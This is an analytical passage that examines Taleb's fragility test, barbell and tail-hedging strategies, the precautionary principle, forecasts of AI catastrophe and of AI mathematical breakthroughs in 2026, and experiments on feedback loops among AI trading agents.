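Here f is the profit or loss from a shock of size *x*, and Δ is a step up or down from *x*. A negative H indicates fragility. With *x* and Δ both at 10 percent, the fund's H is (0 − 35)/2 + 10, or −$7.5 million. The fund loses $10 million if the market falls 10 percent, but an average of $17.5 million if the market is equally likely to stay level or fall 20 percent. Uncertainty about the size of the fall therefore adds $7.5 million to the average loss.

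Taleb and Douady apply the same reasoning to a government that expects 9 percent unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8 percent unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10 percent it would be 550 billion. If those two rates are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion. The government's deficit forecast is therefore 112.5 billion too low on average, even though its unemployment forecast is right on average.

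The test can work even with a poor model. Taleb compares such a model to a faulty ruler, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. Ordinary stress tests usually check one or two scenarios and can miss how fast losses grow beyond them. The bank Dexia got into serious trouble soon after passing a stress test.

The IMF paper compared the two approaches for 12 large American banks. The approaches often agreed, but not for these two banks. The figures are changes in the banks' capital ratios, in percentage points. One step is a typical deviation in credit growth, credit losses and income together.

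| | Bank 3 | Bank 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stress scenario | −8.48 | −15.07 |
| Further change if conditions are one step worse | −7.58 | −1.35 |
| Change if conditions are one step better | +3.38 | +1.03 |
| H | −2.10 | −0.16 |

The stress test ranked Bank 3 as the seventh most vulnerable of the 12 banks, but by fragility it was among the worst two. A regulator who looked only at the stress test would have underestimated the danger to it. Bank 6 ranked second most vulnerable in the stress test but near the safer end by fragility. For that bank, fragility alone would be a worse guide than the stress test. Another bank in the sample started with a capital ratio of about 11 percent, and if Bank 6's was similar, a fall of 15 points would already have ruined it.

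The test can also miss a danger entirely. A bank that has promised to pay out if the market falls more than 30 percent may show steady, proportional losses for falls of 10, 15 and 20 percent. Taleb and Douady suggest trying larger shocks, but Taleb and colleagues admit there is no obvious point to stop. The test also cannot detect a risk that the model leaves out, such as other banks selling the same assets.

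Taleb and Douady exaggerate when they call their method "probability free". The IMF paper sets the size of each step from past variation, so an analyst whose data come from a calm period will test steps that are too small. The ruler comparison also holds only under certain conditions, for example that the model's error does not change direction between moderate and extreme losses.

Taleb calls something "antifragile", the opposite of fragile, if it gains from variability while its losses stay limited, whereas something robust only survives variability. Taleb and Douady's example of antifragility is natural selection, in which a harsh environment benefits the species that survive it but kills others.

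### The barbell

Taleb's best-known way of limiting losses is the barbell, named after the weightlifter's bar with weights only at the ends. An investor with $100,000 in savings might put 90 percent in very safe assets, such as short-term government debt, and the other 10 percent in highly speculative ones. The investor loses $10,000 if every speculative bet fails, and ends up with $190,000 if the speculative part grows tenfold. The limit on the loss does not depend on an estimate of α.

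However, the barbell limits the loss to 10 percent only once. An investor who loses the speculative tenth every year and replaces it from the safe part has about 35 percent of the original money left after ten years. The barbell also doesn't make the speculative bets good. Someone who spends the 10 percent on lottery tickets is protected from disaster but will almost certainly lose money.

This approach assumes that the safe part is safe. German savers who held government bonds in the early 1920s lost nearly everything to inflation. Taleb and Douady make a similar assumption when they call an insured house robust, setting aside the risk that the insurer fails. Many decisions also can't be split 90 to 10. For example, a town whose only land is on a flood plain can't build nine tenths of its houses elsewhere.

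### What tail hedging has earned

An investor who wants to stay mostly in stocks can buy protection against a crash instead. A put option gives its owner the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below the current market price, the option is cheap and usually expires worthless, but its value can rise enormously in a crash. Buying such options regularly is called tail hedging.

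A tail hedge can help even if it loses money on average, because large losses sharply reduce compound growth. Suppose stocks gain 12 percent a year for nine years and lose 50 percent in the tenth. An investor's $100 becomes $139. If the investor also buys a hedge that costs 2 percent of the portfolio every year and pays 18 percent in the crash, the $100 becomes $156, even though the hedge costs 20 percent in total and pays back only 18. If the hedge paid only 10 percent, the investor would end up with $137, so hedging helps only when its price is low enough relative to its payout.

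The best-known firm in this business is Universa Investments, which Mark Spitznagel founded in 2007 and Taleb advises. It reportedly gained more than 100 percent in the 2008 crisis. It reported a gain of 3,612 percent for March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, and 4,144 percent for the year through March, according to Bloomberg's *Nassim Taleb-Advised Universa Tail Fund Returned 3,600% in March* (2020).

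These percentages depend heavily on the base used to calculate them. Bloomberg's *Another Tail Risk Hedge Fund Had Eye-Popping Returns in March* (2020) reported that another hedging firm, LongTail Alpha, gained 929 percent that month on the money it had spent on options, but 157 percent when the base included the cash its clients held in reserve.

Universa's own figures contain a similar gap. Institutional Investor's *If You Used This Hedging Strategy, You'd Be Sleeping at Night Right Now* (2020) describes the portfolio Universa recommends, with 3.33 percent in its fund and the rest in the S&P 500. That portfolio gained 0.4 percent in March 2020, while the index fell more than 12 percent. The hedge must therefore have earned about 12 percent of the whole portfolio's value, an excellent result, but between three and four times the money allocated to it rather than 36 times.

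In 2020, Taleb quarreled publicly with AQR, an investment firm run by Cliff Asness, over the cost of hedging. AQR's side argued that buying puts costs too much over the long run and that investors have cheaper ways to limit their losses. Aaron Brown, who had criticized *The Black Swan* in 2007, then recalculated Universa's returns. He had previously headed financial market research at AQR, according to his column *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning* (2026). A summary that Tetlock circulated gives Brown's figures as a gain of 12.8 percent in March 2020 and an average monthly loss of 0.22 percent.

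Brown's 12.8 percent is close to the 12 percent implied by Universa's recommended portfolio, so the two sides disagree less about the amount than about how to present it. By his figures, the March gain paid for just under five years of ordinary losses. The hedge would therefore seem cheap to investors who expect a crash like that every four years and expensive to those who expect one every fifteen, but Taleb says nobody can estimate the frequency of crashes well.

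Tetlock and his colleagues challenged Taleb to publish his hedging record. Taleb and his colleagues replied in 2023 that it was unscientific to draw general conclusions from a single track record, especially in trading, where a good record can hide tail risks. They also said that qualified investors had always been able to see the audited returns, that Brown had never asked for them, and that he had a severe conflict of interest.

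No fund's record could settle a mathematical dispute about forecasts and tails. But whether tail hedging is worth its price is an empirical question, and the full record is the best available evidence on it. Taleb's point about single records also limits what his supporters can claim from March 2020.

Shortly before that crash, CalPERS, California's public pension fund and the largest in the United States, gave up its tail hedges, including one with Universa. Its managers considered them too expensive and too hard to expand to a fund of its size. Press reports put the missed gain at more than $1 billion, but $1 billion was only about a quarter of 1 percent of the fund's assets. The hedges were too small to protect the fund from a crash, which partly supports the managers' view that they were hard to expand.

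The dispute over Universa's percentage returns has continued. In January 2023 Spitznagel told clients that a small allocation to Universa had been like an "annuity paying 114% a year". BNN Bloomberg's *Why One Firm's 3,612% Return Is Drawing the Ire of Hedge Funds* describes how rival managers attacked the calculation. Hedgeweek's *Black Swan hedge fund Universa up 100% amid April volatility, says allocator* reports a further gain during the market turmoil of April 2025 and an average return on capital of more than 100 percent since 2007. Such an average is a poor guide to what clients ended up with. A fund that gains 400 percent one year and loses 80 percent the next has an average annual return of 160 percent, even though its investors have made no money.

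Tail hedges can also fail when markets fall slowly. If an investor's options pay only when the market drops more than 15 percent in a month, five monthly falls of 6 percent will cost 27 percent of the portfolio without triggering the options. The seller of the options may also go bankrupt in a crash.

### Ruin and the precautionary principle

A hedge passes a loss to somebody else, so it can't help if everyone is ruined together. For such cases, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a much stricter rule. Under this rule, nobody should take an action that people suspect could cause severe harm worldwide until its supporters have shown with near-certainty that it is safe.

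"The Precautionary Principle," a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, reserves the principle for harm that is irreversible and can spread through the whole system. It recommends judging small-scale nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, because even a terrible accident stays fairly local and engineers have studied the risks closely.

The first argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when they are repeated. Someone who takes a risk of ruin *p* a total of *n* times survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A 1 percent risk taken 100 times leaves a 37 percent chance of survival, and taken 500 times it leaves less than 1 percent, even though each decision may look reasonable by itself. Taleb and colleagues therefore want people to treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

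This goes too far, because ruin is inevitable only if the risk keeps coming back at a similar level. If the first risk is 1 percent and each later one is half the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 98 percent. Taleb and colleagues reply that whoever accepts one "one-off" risk will accept the next for the same reason. That is a fair warning about institutions, but a society could also limit the total risk it accepts, which would require estimating probabilities.

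The second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and any nonzero chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. But doing nothing can also risk ruin. Suppose a new vaccine has a one in a million chance of causing a global catastrophe, but without it there is a one in 10,000 chance that a pandemic ends civilisation. Both choices then have infinite expected harm, and the only sensible way to choose is to compare the probabilities.

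Taleb and colleagues make a stronger point about scepticism towards climate models. They argue that greater uncertainty makes extremes more likely in both directions, and that good surprises can't compensate for ruin, so anyone who distrusts the models should want more caution. This answers the common objection that the models are too uncertain to justify action. The argument holds as long as the uncertainty extends to ruinous outcomes.

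### Which stories of ruin to believe

Tetlock and colleagues object that the principle lets anyone block an action by inventing a frightening enough story. They mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would destroy the Earth. They ask how improbable such a story must be before even Taleb's side would dismiss it. Preparing for every threat would be impossibly expensive, so in their view people who choose among threats are relying on probabilities, even if they don't admit it.

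Taleb and colleagues partly answer this by saying that scientists can often work out whether harm could spread through a system without knowing how likely the harm is. This rules out global harm from many threats, including most industrial accidents, but not from the collider, since a disaster that swallowed the Earth would be global. Physicists dismissed that fear mainly because cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider's collisions, without destroying it.

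Taleb and colleagues reason similarly about nature, treating some risks as having "practically" zero probability because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. That is a reasonable probability judgement, so Tetlock and colleagues are right on this point. But they have not shown that anyone can make such judgements well for a new technology with no record. Tetlock has suggested that both sides of such disputes make short-term forecasts on the key issues and stake their credibility on the results. This might expose people who exaggerate, but it would not directly test a claim about ruin.

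The principle has the fewest drawbacks when the precaution is temporary and the harm would be lasting. Taleb and two colleagues used this kind of reasoning in their January 2020 note on the coronavirus. A government can lift travel restrictions after a few weeks if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot undo the spread of a virus. A permanent ban on a useful technology is much harder to justify.

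### The case of genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues argue for severe limits on genetically modified crops. These crops can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then undo the mixing. By 2014, modified varieties made up almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of American soybeans, so a hidden danger to health would affect nearly everyone. An engineered variety can cover a continent before anyone notices a problem, whereas traditional breeders changed crops slowly and a harmful variety tended to die out locally.

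Biologists and risk writers attacked almost every step of the argument. The Parrott Lab, a crop research group at the University of Georgia, summarised the scenario as a modified crop taking over the world's fields before a new disease wipes it out. It said the argument ignored biological constraints. David Ropeik judged the case for ruin largely speculative in *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs through a precautionary lens*, published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website sympathetic to biotechnology. He wrote that none of the studies the case relied on pointed to anything like the end of life on Earth.

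Another article on the same site, *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (2015), objects that "GMO" is not a meaningful category of risk. In *The Precautionary Principle*, on their project page, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues reply that by "GMO" they mean transgenic crops, which contain transferred genes, and that these belong in a different risk class from conventionally bred crops. A rebuttal, *Logic for using precautionary principle with GMOs faulty*, denies that the line is so clear, because the environment also selects among engineered plants.

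The statistician Andrew Gelman was more sympathetic. Gelman (2015) liked a reply to a biologist in which Taleb accused critics of a "carpenter fallacy", the mistake of asking the carpenter who built a roulette wheel about the odds of the game. Knowing how to modify a gene does not make someone an expert on fat tails, but biologists may still know something relevant, just as a carpenter may well know whether the wheel is tilted. Taleb's principle applies only if the harm can spread and nobody can undo it, and biologists are best placed to find out whether that is true of a crop.

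The worry about depending on a single crop is better founded, but it isn't specific to genetic engineering. The potatoes that failed in Ireland in the 1840s were conventionally bred. Planting many varieties would reduce that danger for both engineered and conventional crops, without a ban on either.

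## Judging whether an AI catastrophe would be a Black Swan

For decades, people have written about catastrophes caused by advanced AI, but none has happened. Their expectations are therefore well documented but can't be compared with an actual event. To judge whether such a catastrophe would be a Black Swan, it is useful to ask whether a named observer takes the possibility into account at all when making decisions today.

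### A known danger with an unknown path

Many observers have considered the possibility of an AI catastrophe. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25 percent. Experts give an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3 percent chance by 2030 and a 2 percent chance by 2050. Even the lower figures come from people who know of the danger and could act on it, so for them a catastrophe would be a grey swan. If Anthropic's directors called one a Black Swan, Amodei's estimate would be evidence against them. A catastrophe would still be a Black Swan for a shopkeeper who has only thought of AI as a way to write emails.

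The way an AI catastrophe happened could still surprise nearly everyone. A government might spend years guarding against diseases designed with AI and then lose control of its electricity grid. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 paper by the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes research that helps explain why people judge such paths badly. One group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher figures, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely.

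A detailed story about an AI disaster can therefore seem more probable than it is. But people also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will happen. If seven independent paths to catastrophe each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 52 percent. Finding a fatal flaw in one story rules out only that path.

The third attribute in Taleb's definition of a Black Swan is that people explain the event afterwards, but after human extinction nobody would be left to do so. Taken literally, the definition implies that extinction could never be a Black Swan. A test based only on prior expectations and impact avoids this odd result, but people would have to apply it before the event.

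Yudkowsky used Taleb's idea to argue that people probably underrate threats to humanity as a whole. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and they have no example of human extinction to recall. Residents of flood plains similarly tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst that can happen. Hindsight bias also makes people expect to see the next disaster coming.

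Yudkowsky describes an experiment based on a real negligence case about a flood. Of the people told only what the city had known beforehand, 24 percent thought it should have taken precautions. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57 percent called the city negligent, and warning people about hindsight bias made no real difference. When a disaster looks predictable in hindsight, people also prepare too narrowly for a repeat of it. After September 11, American regulators banned box cutters from planes, but Yudkowsky thinks the broader lesson was to prepare for the unexpected.

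These biases are a reason to distrust low estimates, but they do not show how much higher the estimates should be. Humanity has never experienced most imagined catastrophes, including impossible ones, so a lack of precedent is weak evidence about whether a particular danger is real.

### Whether anyone can predict an invention

Some sceptics doubt that anyone can say anything useful about a technology that does not exist yet. Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. But he allowed that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

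Taleb illustrates the difficulty in *The Black Swan* with a Stone Age thinker who has to write a forecast for the tribe's chief planner. The forecast will miss almost everything important if it leaves out the wheel, but a thinker who can describe the wheel already knows how to build one.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi uses similar reasoning to dismiss concern about superhuman AI. In a video for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, she says the fear depends on recursive self-improvement, in which machines build machines smarter than themselves. She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations this would take, because anyone who knew would already have built such a machine. She concludes that there is "no rational basis for concern".

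In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that this argument would rule out concern about any technology that nobody has built, because nothing in it is specific to AI. It would also leave economists with no basis for forecasting growth, since new technology is the main source of growth.

Häggström also points to nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In August 1939, the Einstein–Szilard letter warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, which did not yet exist. By Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was right to dismiss the idea and the letter had no rational basis.

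The letter is a slightly awkward example because physicists had already discovered nuclear fission and had some idea of how a bomb might work. Szilard's position in 1933 is a closer parallel, since he had thought of a chain reaction but did not know which element could sustain one. His success does not show that such foresight is reliable, because many other predictions about technology have failed, including several about cheap fusion power. But Häggström only needs to show that it can be reasonable to worry about a technology before anyone knows how to build it.

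Hattiangadi has a stronger case against people who say superhuman AI is *likely* by 2030, since a claim of high probability needs evidence too. But she wrongly concludes from the lack of such evidence that there is no reason for concern. If nobody can foresee the discovery that would make AI dangerous, we cannot be sure it is far away.

She also conflates knowing how to build something with knowing what it could do. The Stone Age thinker could not have drawn a wheel, but might have noticed that moving a large stone took a hundred people and that an easier method would change a great deal. Taleb's point limits what people can say about designs and dates, but they can still ask what would follow if someone found such a method, which is close to the kind of prediction Popper allowed.

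### Forecasts of catastrophe

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of global disasters from any cause by 2100. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI.

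The participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them, but neither side moved the other much. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a forecast about 2100 is unlikely to embarrass anyone soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. This counts somewhat against the worried group, but people who expect danger only from much more capable AI would also make moderate short-term forecasts.

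Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave AI a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

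Such questions are hard to find because the gap is so large. To move from 0.12 to 20 percent, a sceptic would have to see evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Evidence ten times as likely would bring the sceptic only to about 1.2 percent.

Waiting to see whether an AI catastrophe happens will do little to settle how likely one was. Suppose one person gives it a 10 percent chance by 2030 and another gives it 0.3 percent. If none happens by then, that is only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to record that a warning was correct, so the record of extinction warnings can contain only ones that have not come true.

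### What the mathematics results of 2026 surprised

Forecasts of AI's abilities are much easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament's predictions with AI's scores on three tests and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best high school students. The tests were MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

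| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better here, but not necessarily because they had better judgement. On climate technology, they were further off than the superforecasters. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. Experts may expect technology in their own field to advance quickly, which was right for AI but wrong for carbon capture.

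AI's mathematical results in 2026 are a better test of surprise, because people had named some of the problems long before. The Olympiad result of July 2025 shocked mathematicians. But Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that it did not necessarily mean AI would do important research, because Olympiad problems have known answers.

Williams (2026) describes three mathematical results that followed in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the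 company's AI, Claude. He released the proof on 20 November, and independent mathematicians confirmed it by computer the next day.

OpenAI had also released hundreds of results at once on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 solved or partly solved problems out of about 4,000 that the company had given its model. Other counts run as high as 722 manuscripts. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) said this run of results had no precedent in the history of science.

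Several groups had made relevant forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked 339 experts whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040, but a quarter gave less than 30 percent and another quarter more than 81 percent. The medians for 2030 appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user called isinlor (2020) had asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

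| Forecaster | Date | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2025 | Will AI solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2030? | 20.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2025 | The same | 20.5% |
| Metaculus | November 2025 | Will AI solve the next Millennium problem? | 38% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | When will someone settle the Riemann hypothesis? | 2040s |
| Terence Tao, mathematician | October 2026 | When might an AI-assisted proof of it come? | 2050 |
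| Metaculus | Days before the proof | When will someone settle it? | 2035 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | Will another Millennium problem fall by the end of the year? | 10% |

The later forecasts in the table come from Williams, from Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and from Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

The rules of some questions make the forecasters look less accurate than they were. The Clay Institute waits at least two years before accepting a solution, so Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who had read the rules, gave 2 percent for 2027 but 40 percent for 2030. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) required that an AI work independently and that a journal publish the proof. Its median date in June 2026 was December 2035, but Alpöge's proof would probably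 not have counted, because he guided Claude's approach.

Mayland also took into account a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although OpenAI solved one first.

For the forecasters as a group, AI's success with famous problems was a grey swan, because they had named the event and given it about a one in five chance by 2030. It came sooner than they expected, but even the superforecasters' last estimate of 10 percent was not clearly wrong, since events with that probability should happen one time in ten. The Metaculus median date of 2035 also left some room for an early proof. If the chance was the same every year, a median nine years away implies about 7 percent a year, or just under 1 percent for the last six weeks of 2026.

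Claude's own forecast was much more confident. In an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave a 0.05 percent chance of a solution within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5 percent badly miscalibrated. The forecast did not account for the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

Some mathematicians had dismissed AI as too error-prone to be useful. AI's results in mathematics were a Black Swan for a mathematician who, in early 2025, was planning a career around proving theorems and gave no thought to AI. Häggström writes that mathematical problem-solving is no longer primarily a human activity, which would make the impact on that person extreme.

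The warning signs look clearer in hindsight. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude had raised the share known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. This now looks like an obvious omen, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

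Such dated evidence matters because memory can be wrong, as Häggström found with his own. He planned to cite a 2019 essay in which he remembered the blogger Scott Alexander using the Riemann hypothesis as an example of what a future AI might solve. When he checked, the essay used a different problem, P versus NP.

Popper's argument does apply to the details of the proof. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind it begins only on 6 October, so nobody could have described its method in August. People could still name the problem in advance and estimate, even if badly, when someone would solve it. The proof also weakens Hattiangadi's argument, because people had built Claude, which helped find steps that nobody could have listed beforehand.

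### From missed capabilities to forecasts of harm

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. In 2025 the average expert in Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 28 percent chance that AI would barely improve by 2030, but it has already improved more than that.

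It may seem to follow that forecasts of catastrophe are too low by a similar margin. But such a forecast combines two estimates:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes capable of it) × P(catastrophe, given that capability)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that AI becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance that it causes one if it does. The overall forecast is 0.2 percent. If AI then becomes capable enough, the forecast rises to 1 percent. It will rise further only if the forecaster also raises the second estimate, and a proof about prime numbers gives little reason to do so.

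The same arithmetic applies to the sceptics who gave a catastrophe a 0.12 percent chance by 2100. Accepting that dangerous AI was coming would, by itself, raise their estimate to 20 percent only if they had given such AI a 0.6 percent chance of arriving this century. If they thought its arrival was more likely than that, they must also disagree with the concerned group about what capable AI would do. Faster progress could still affect their view of what it would do, because people would have less time to learn how to control it.

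The mathematics results matter more for judging danger if the same ability extends to other work. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the obvious "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. He argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Williams replies that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's argument is reasonable for tasks with a clear test, such as making a program run faster, but weaker for judging which research is worth doing, because a wrong answer may take years to discover.

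Another objection is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who also warns about the risks of AI, accepted the point but replied that much more efficient AI methods might be easier to find than expected too. His reply is a good reason for uncertainty, but it does not show that such methods exist.

Forecasters can also decide in advance how much a surprise should change whom they trust. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano bet on whether AI would reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano suggested giving Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own if Yudkowsky won, but giving his own views only 1.1 times the weight of Yudkowsky's if he won himself. These weights are based on the ratio of the probabilities the two men had assigned to the outcome. Yudkowsky's views would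 gain more weight from a win because he had given the unlikely result about twice the probability that Christiano had.

Doubling the weight of the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would raise the average forecast across the two groups from about 10 to 13 percent. In the tournament, experts gave each of the four AI results two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. Multiplying those ratios would give the experts 65 times the weight, but the four results came from the same rapid progress, so they aren't independent evidence. Even doubling the weight assumes that people who forecast AI's abilities well also forecast its harms well, and the tournament showed no clear link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk.

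People can also overcorrect after a surprise. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the prediction market odds that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 percent to over 50 percent. Mowshowitz thought 5 percent had been too low but called the jump an overreaction.

AI systems may eventually produce better forecasts of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute now uses a group of AI models to track the chance of various catastrophes. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' accuracy declines on less familiar kinds of question.

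## Finding feedback among AI systems and their users

An AI catastrophe might start with one system going wrong, or it might grow out of many systems reacting to one another and to their users, much as a bank run does. Researchers have started looking for such feedback loops in simulated markets and in small teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). They have found some, but nobody has yet documented an extreme loss from one outside a simulation.

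### What makes an AI system a participant

Beinhocker's definition of a reflexive system requires agents that can revise their model of their surroundings. A language model that trades shares seems to qualify. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay fixed while it trades, but it can keep notes. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave each AI trader two text files that carried over from round to round, one for plans and one for lessons. The traders also forecast prices, and their trades followed their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do.

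Influence between AI systems is harder to detect. If a thousand AI traders sell because they have all read the same bad news, the news is a common cause, and there is no feedback unless their selling triggers more selling. Many studies of AI measure only how similarly the systems behave. Similar behavior makes a feedback loop more dangerous but does not show that one exists.

### Markets full of similar traders

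The main worry about AI in markets is that many firms will use similar models, which will then all sell at once, but in one experiment language models herded less than finance professionals. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a herding study that other researchers had run with 32 professionals. Each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see how others have traded. The models' decisions matched their hints 61 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Others' trades overrode the hint in at most 9 percent of the models' decisions, compared with about 20 percent of the professionals', and in those cases the models usually traded against the crowd.

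The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are well behind current ones. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on maximizing profit, the models did follow others when that was profitable, though still not readily. A trading firm would probably give its models similar guidance.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked instead whether models make the same mistakes. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain. The remaining part was more alike among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. With only seven models, this pattern needs confirming, but its consequence is easy to calculate. If *N* traders each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

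variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

Averaging across a thousand uncorrelated traders cuts the variance to a thousandth of a single trader's. If the correlation between traders is 0.5, averaging across ten cuts it to 55 percent, and averaging across a thousand cuts it only to about 50 percent. Ross and colleagues also found a floor at about half the single-model value, 0.010 compared with 0.021.

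The experimenters then put AI traders into a simulated market. When the traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. But when every trader also read eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error in a market made up entirely of AI traders rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Part of this increase came from the traders following instructions, because the comments told them to use the lower value. The experimenters also supplied the false information themselves, so the result shows the damage from a common cause rather than from a feedback loop.

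These findings are compatible. A trader that ignores the crowd and trusts its own information helps stabilise the market if everyone's information differs, but is dangerous if everyone reads the same feed. *Fin-Bias* (2026) adds that language models tend to follow an analyst's rating when it appears in the text they read. However, neither study that found models acting alike compared them directly with people, so the studies do not show that AI traders herd more than human ones.

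Ouyang and Sui provide better evidence of feedback. In their market, 20 copies of one model trade a share that pays an average dividend of 0.7 per round, while cash earns 5 percent. The share is therefore always worth 0.7/0.05, or 14, and a price far above that is a bubble. The traders expected recent price rises to continue, and during bubbles they wrote about riding the bubble. Bubbles shrank significantly when prompts discouraged these habits and grew when prompts encouraged them. This was a feedback loop because the traders' orders set the price they reacted to. But Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, found weaker bubbles among language models than people usually produce in the same kind of experiment.

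The type of AI also matters. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund whose investors have more reason to withdraw if others do. Programs that learned by trial and error withdrew too often once there was a risk of default, because a few bad experiences strongly influenced their later choices. Language models did not have this problem, but when the outcome depended mainly on what others would do, copies with identical instructions formed different beliefs, and only some withdrew. The result was hard to predict, but almost the opposite of everyone selling together.

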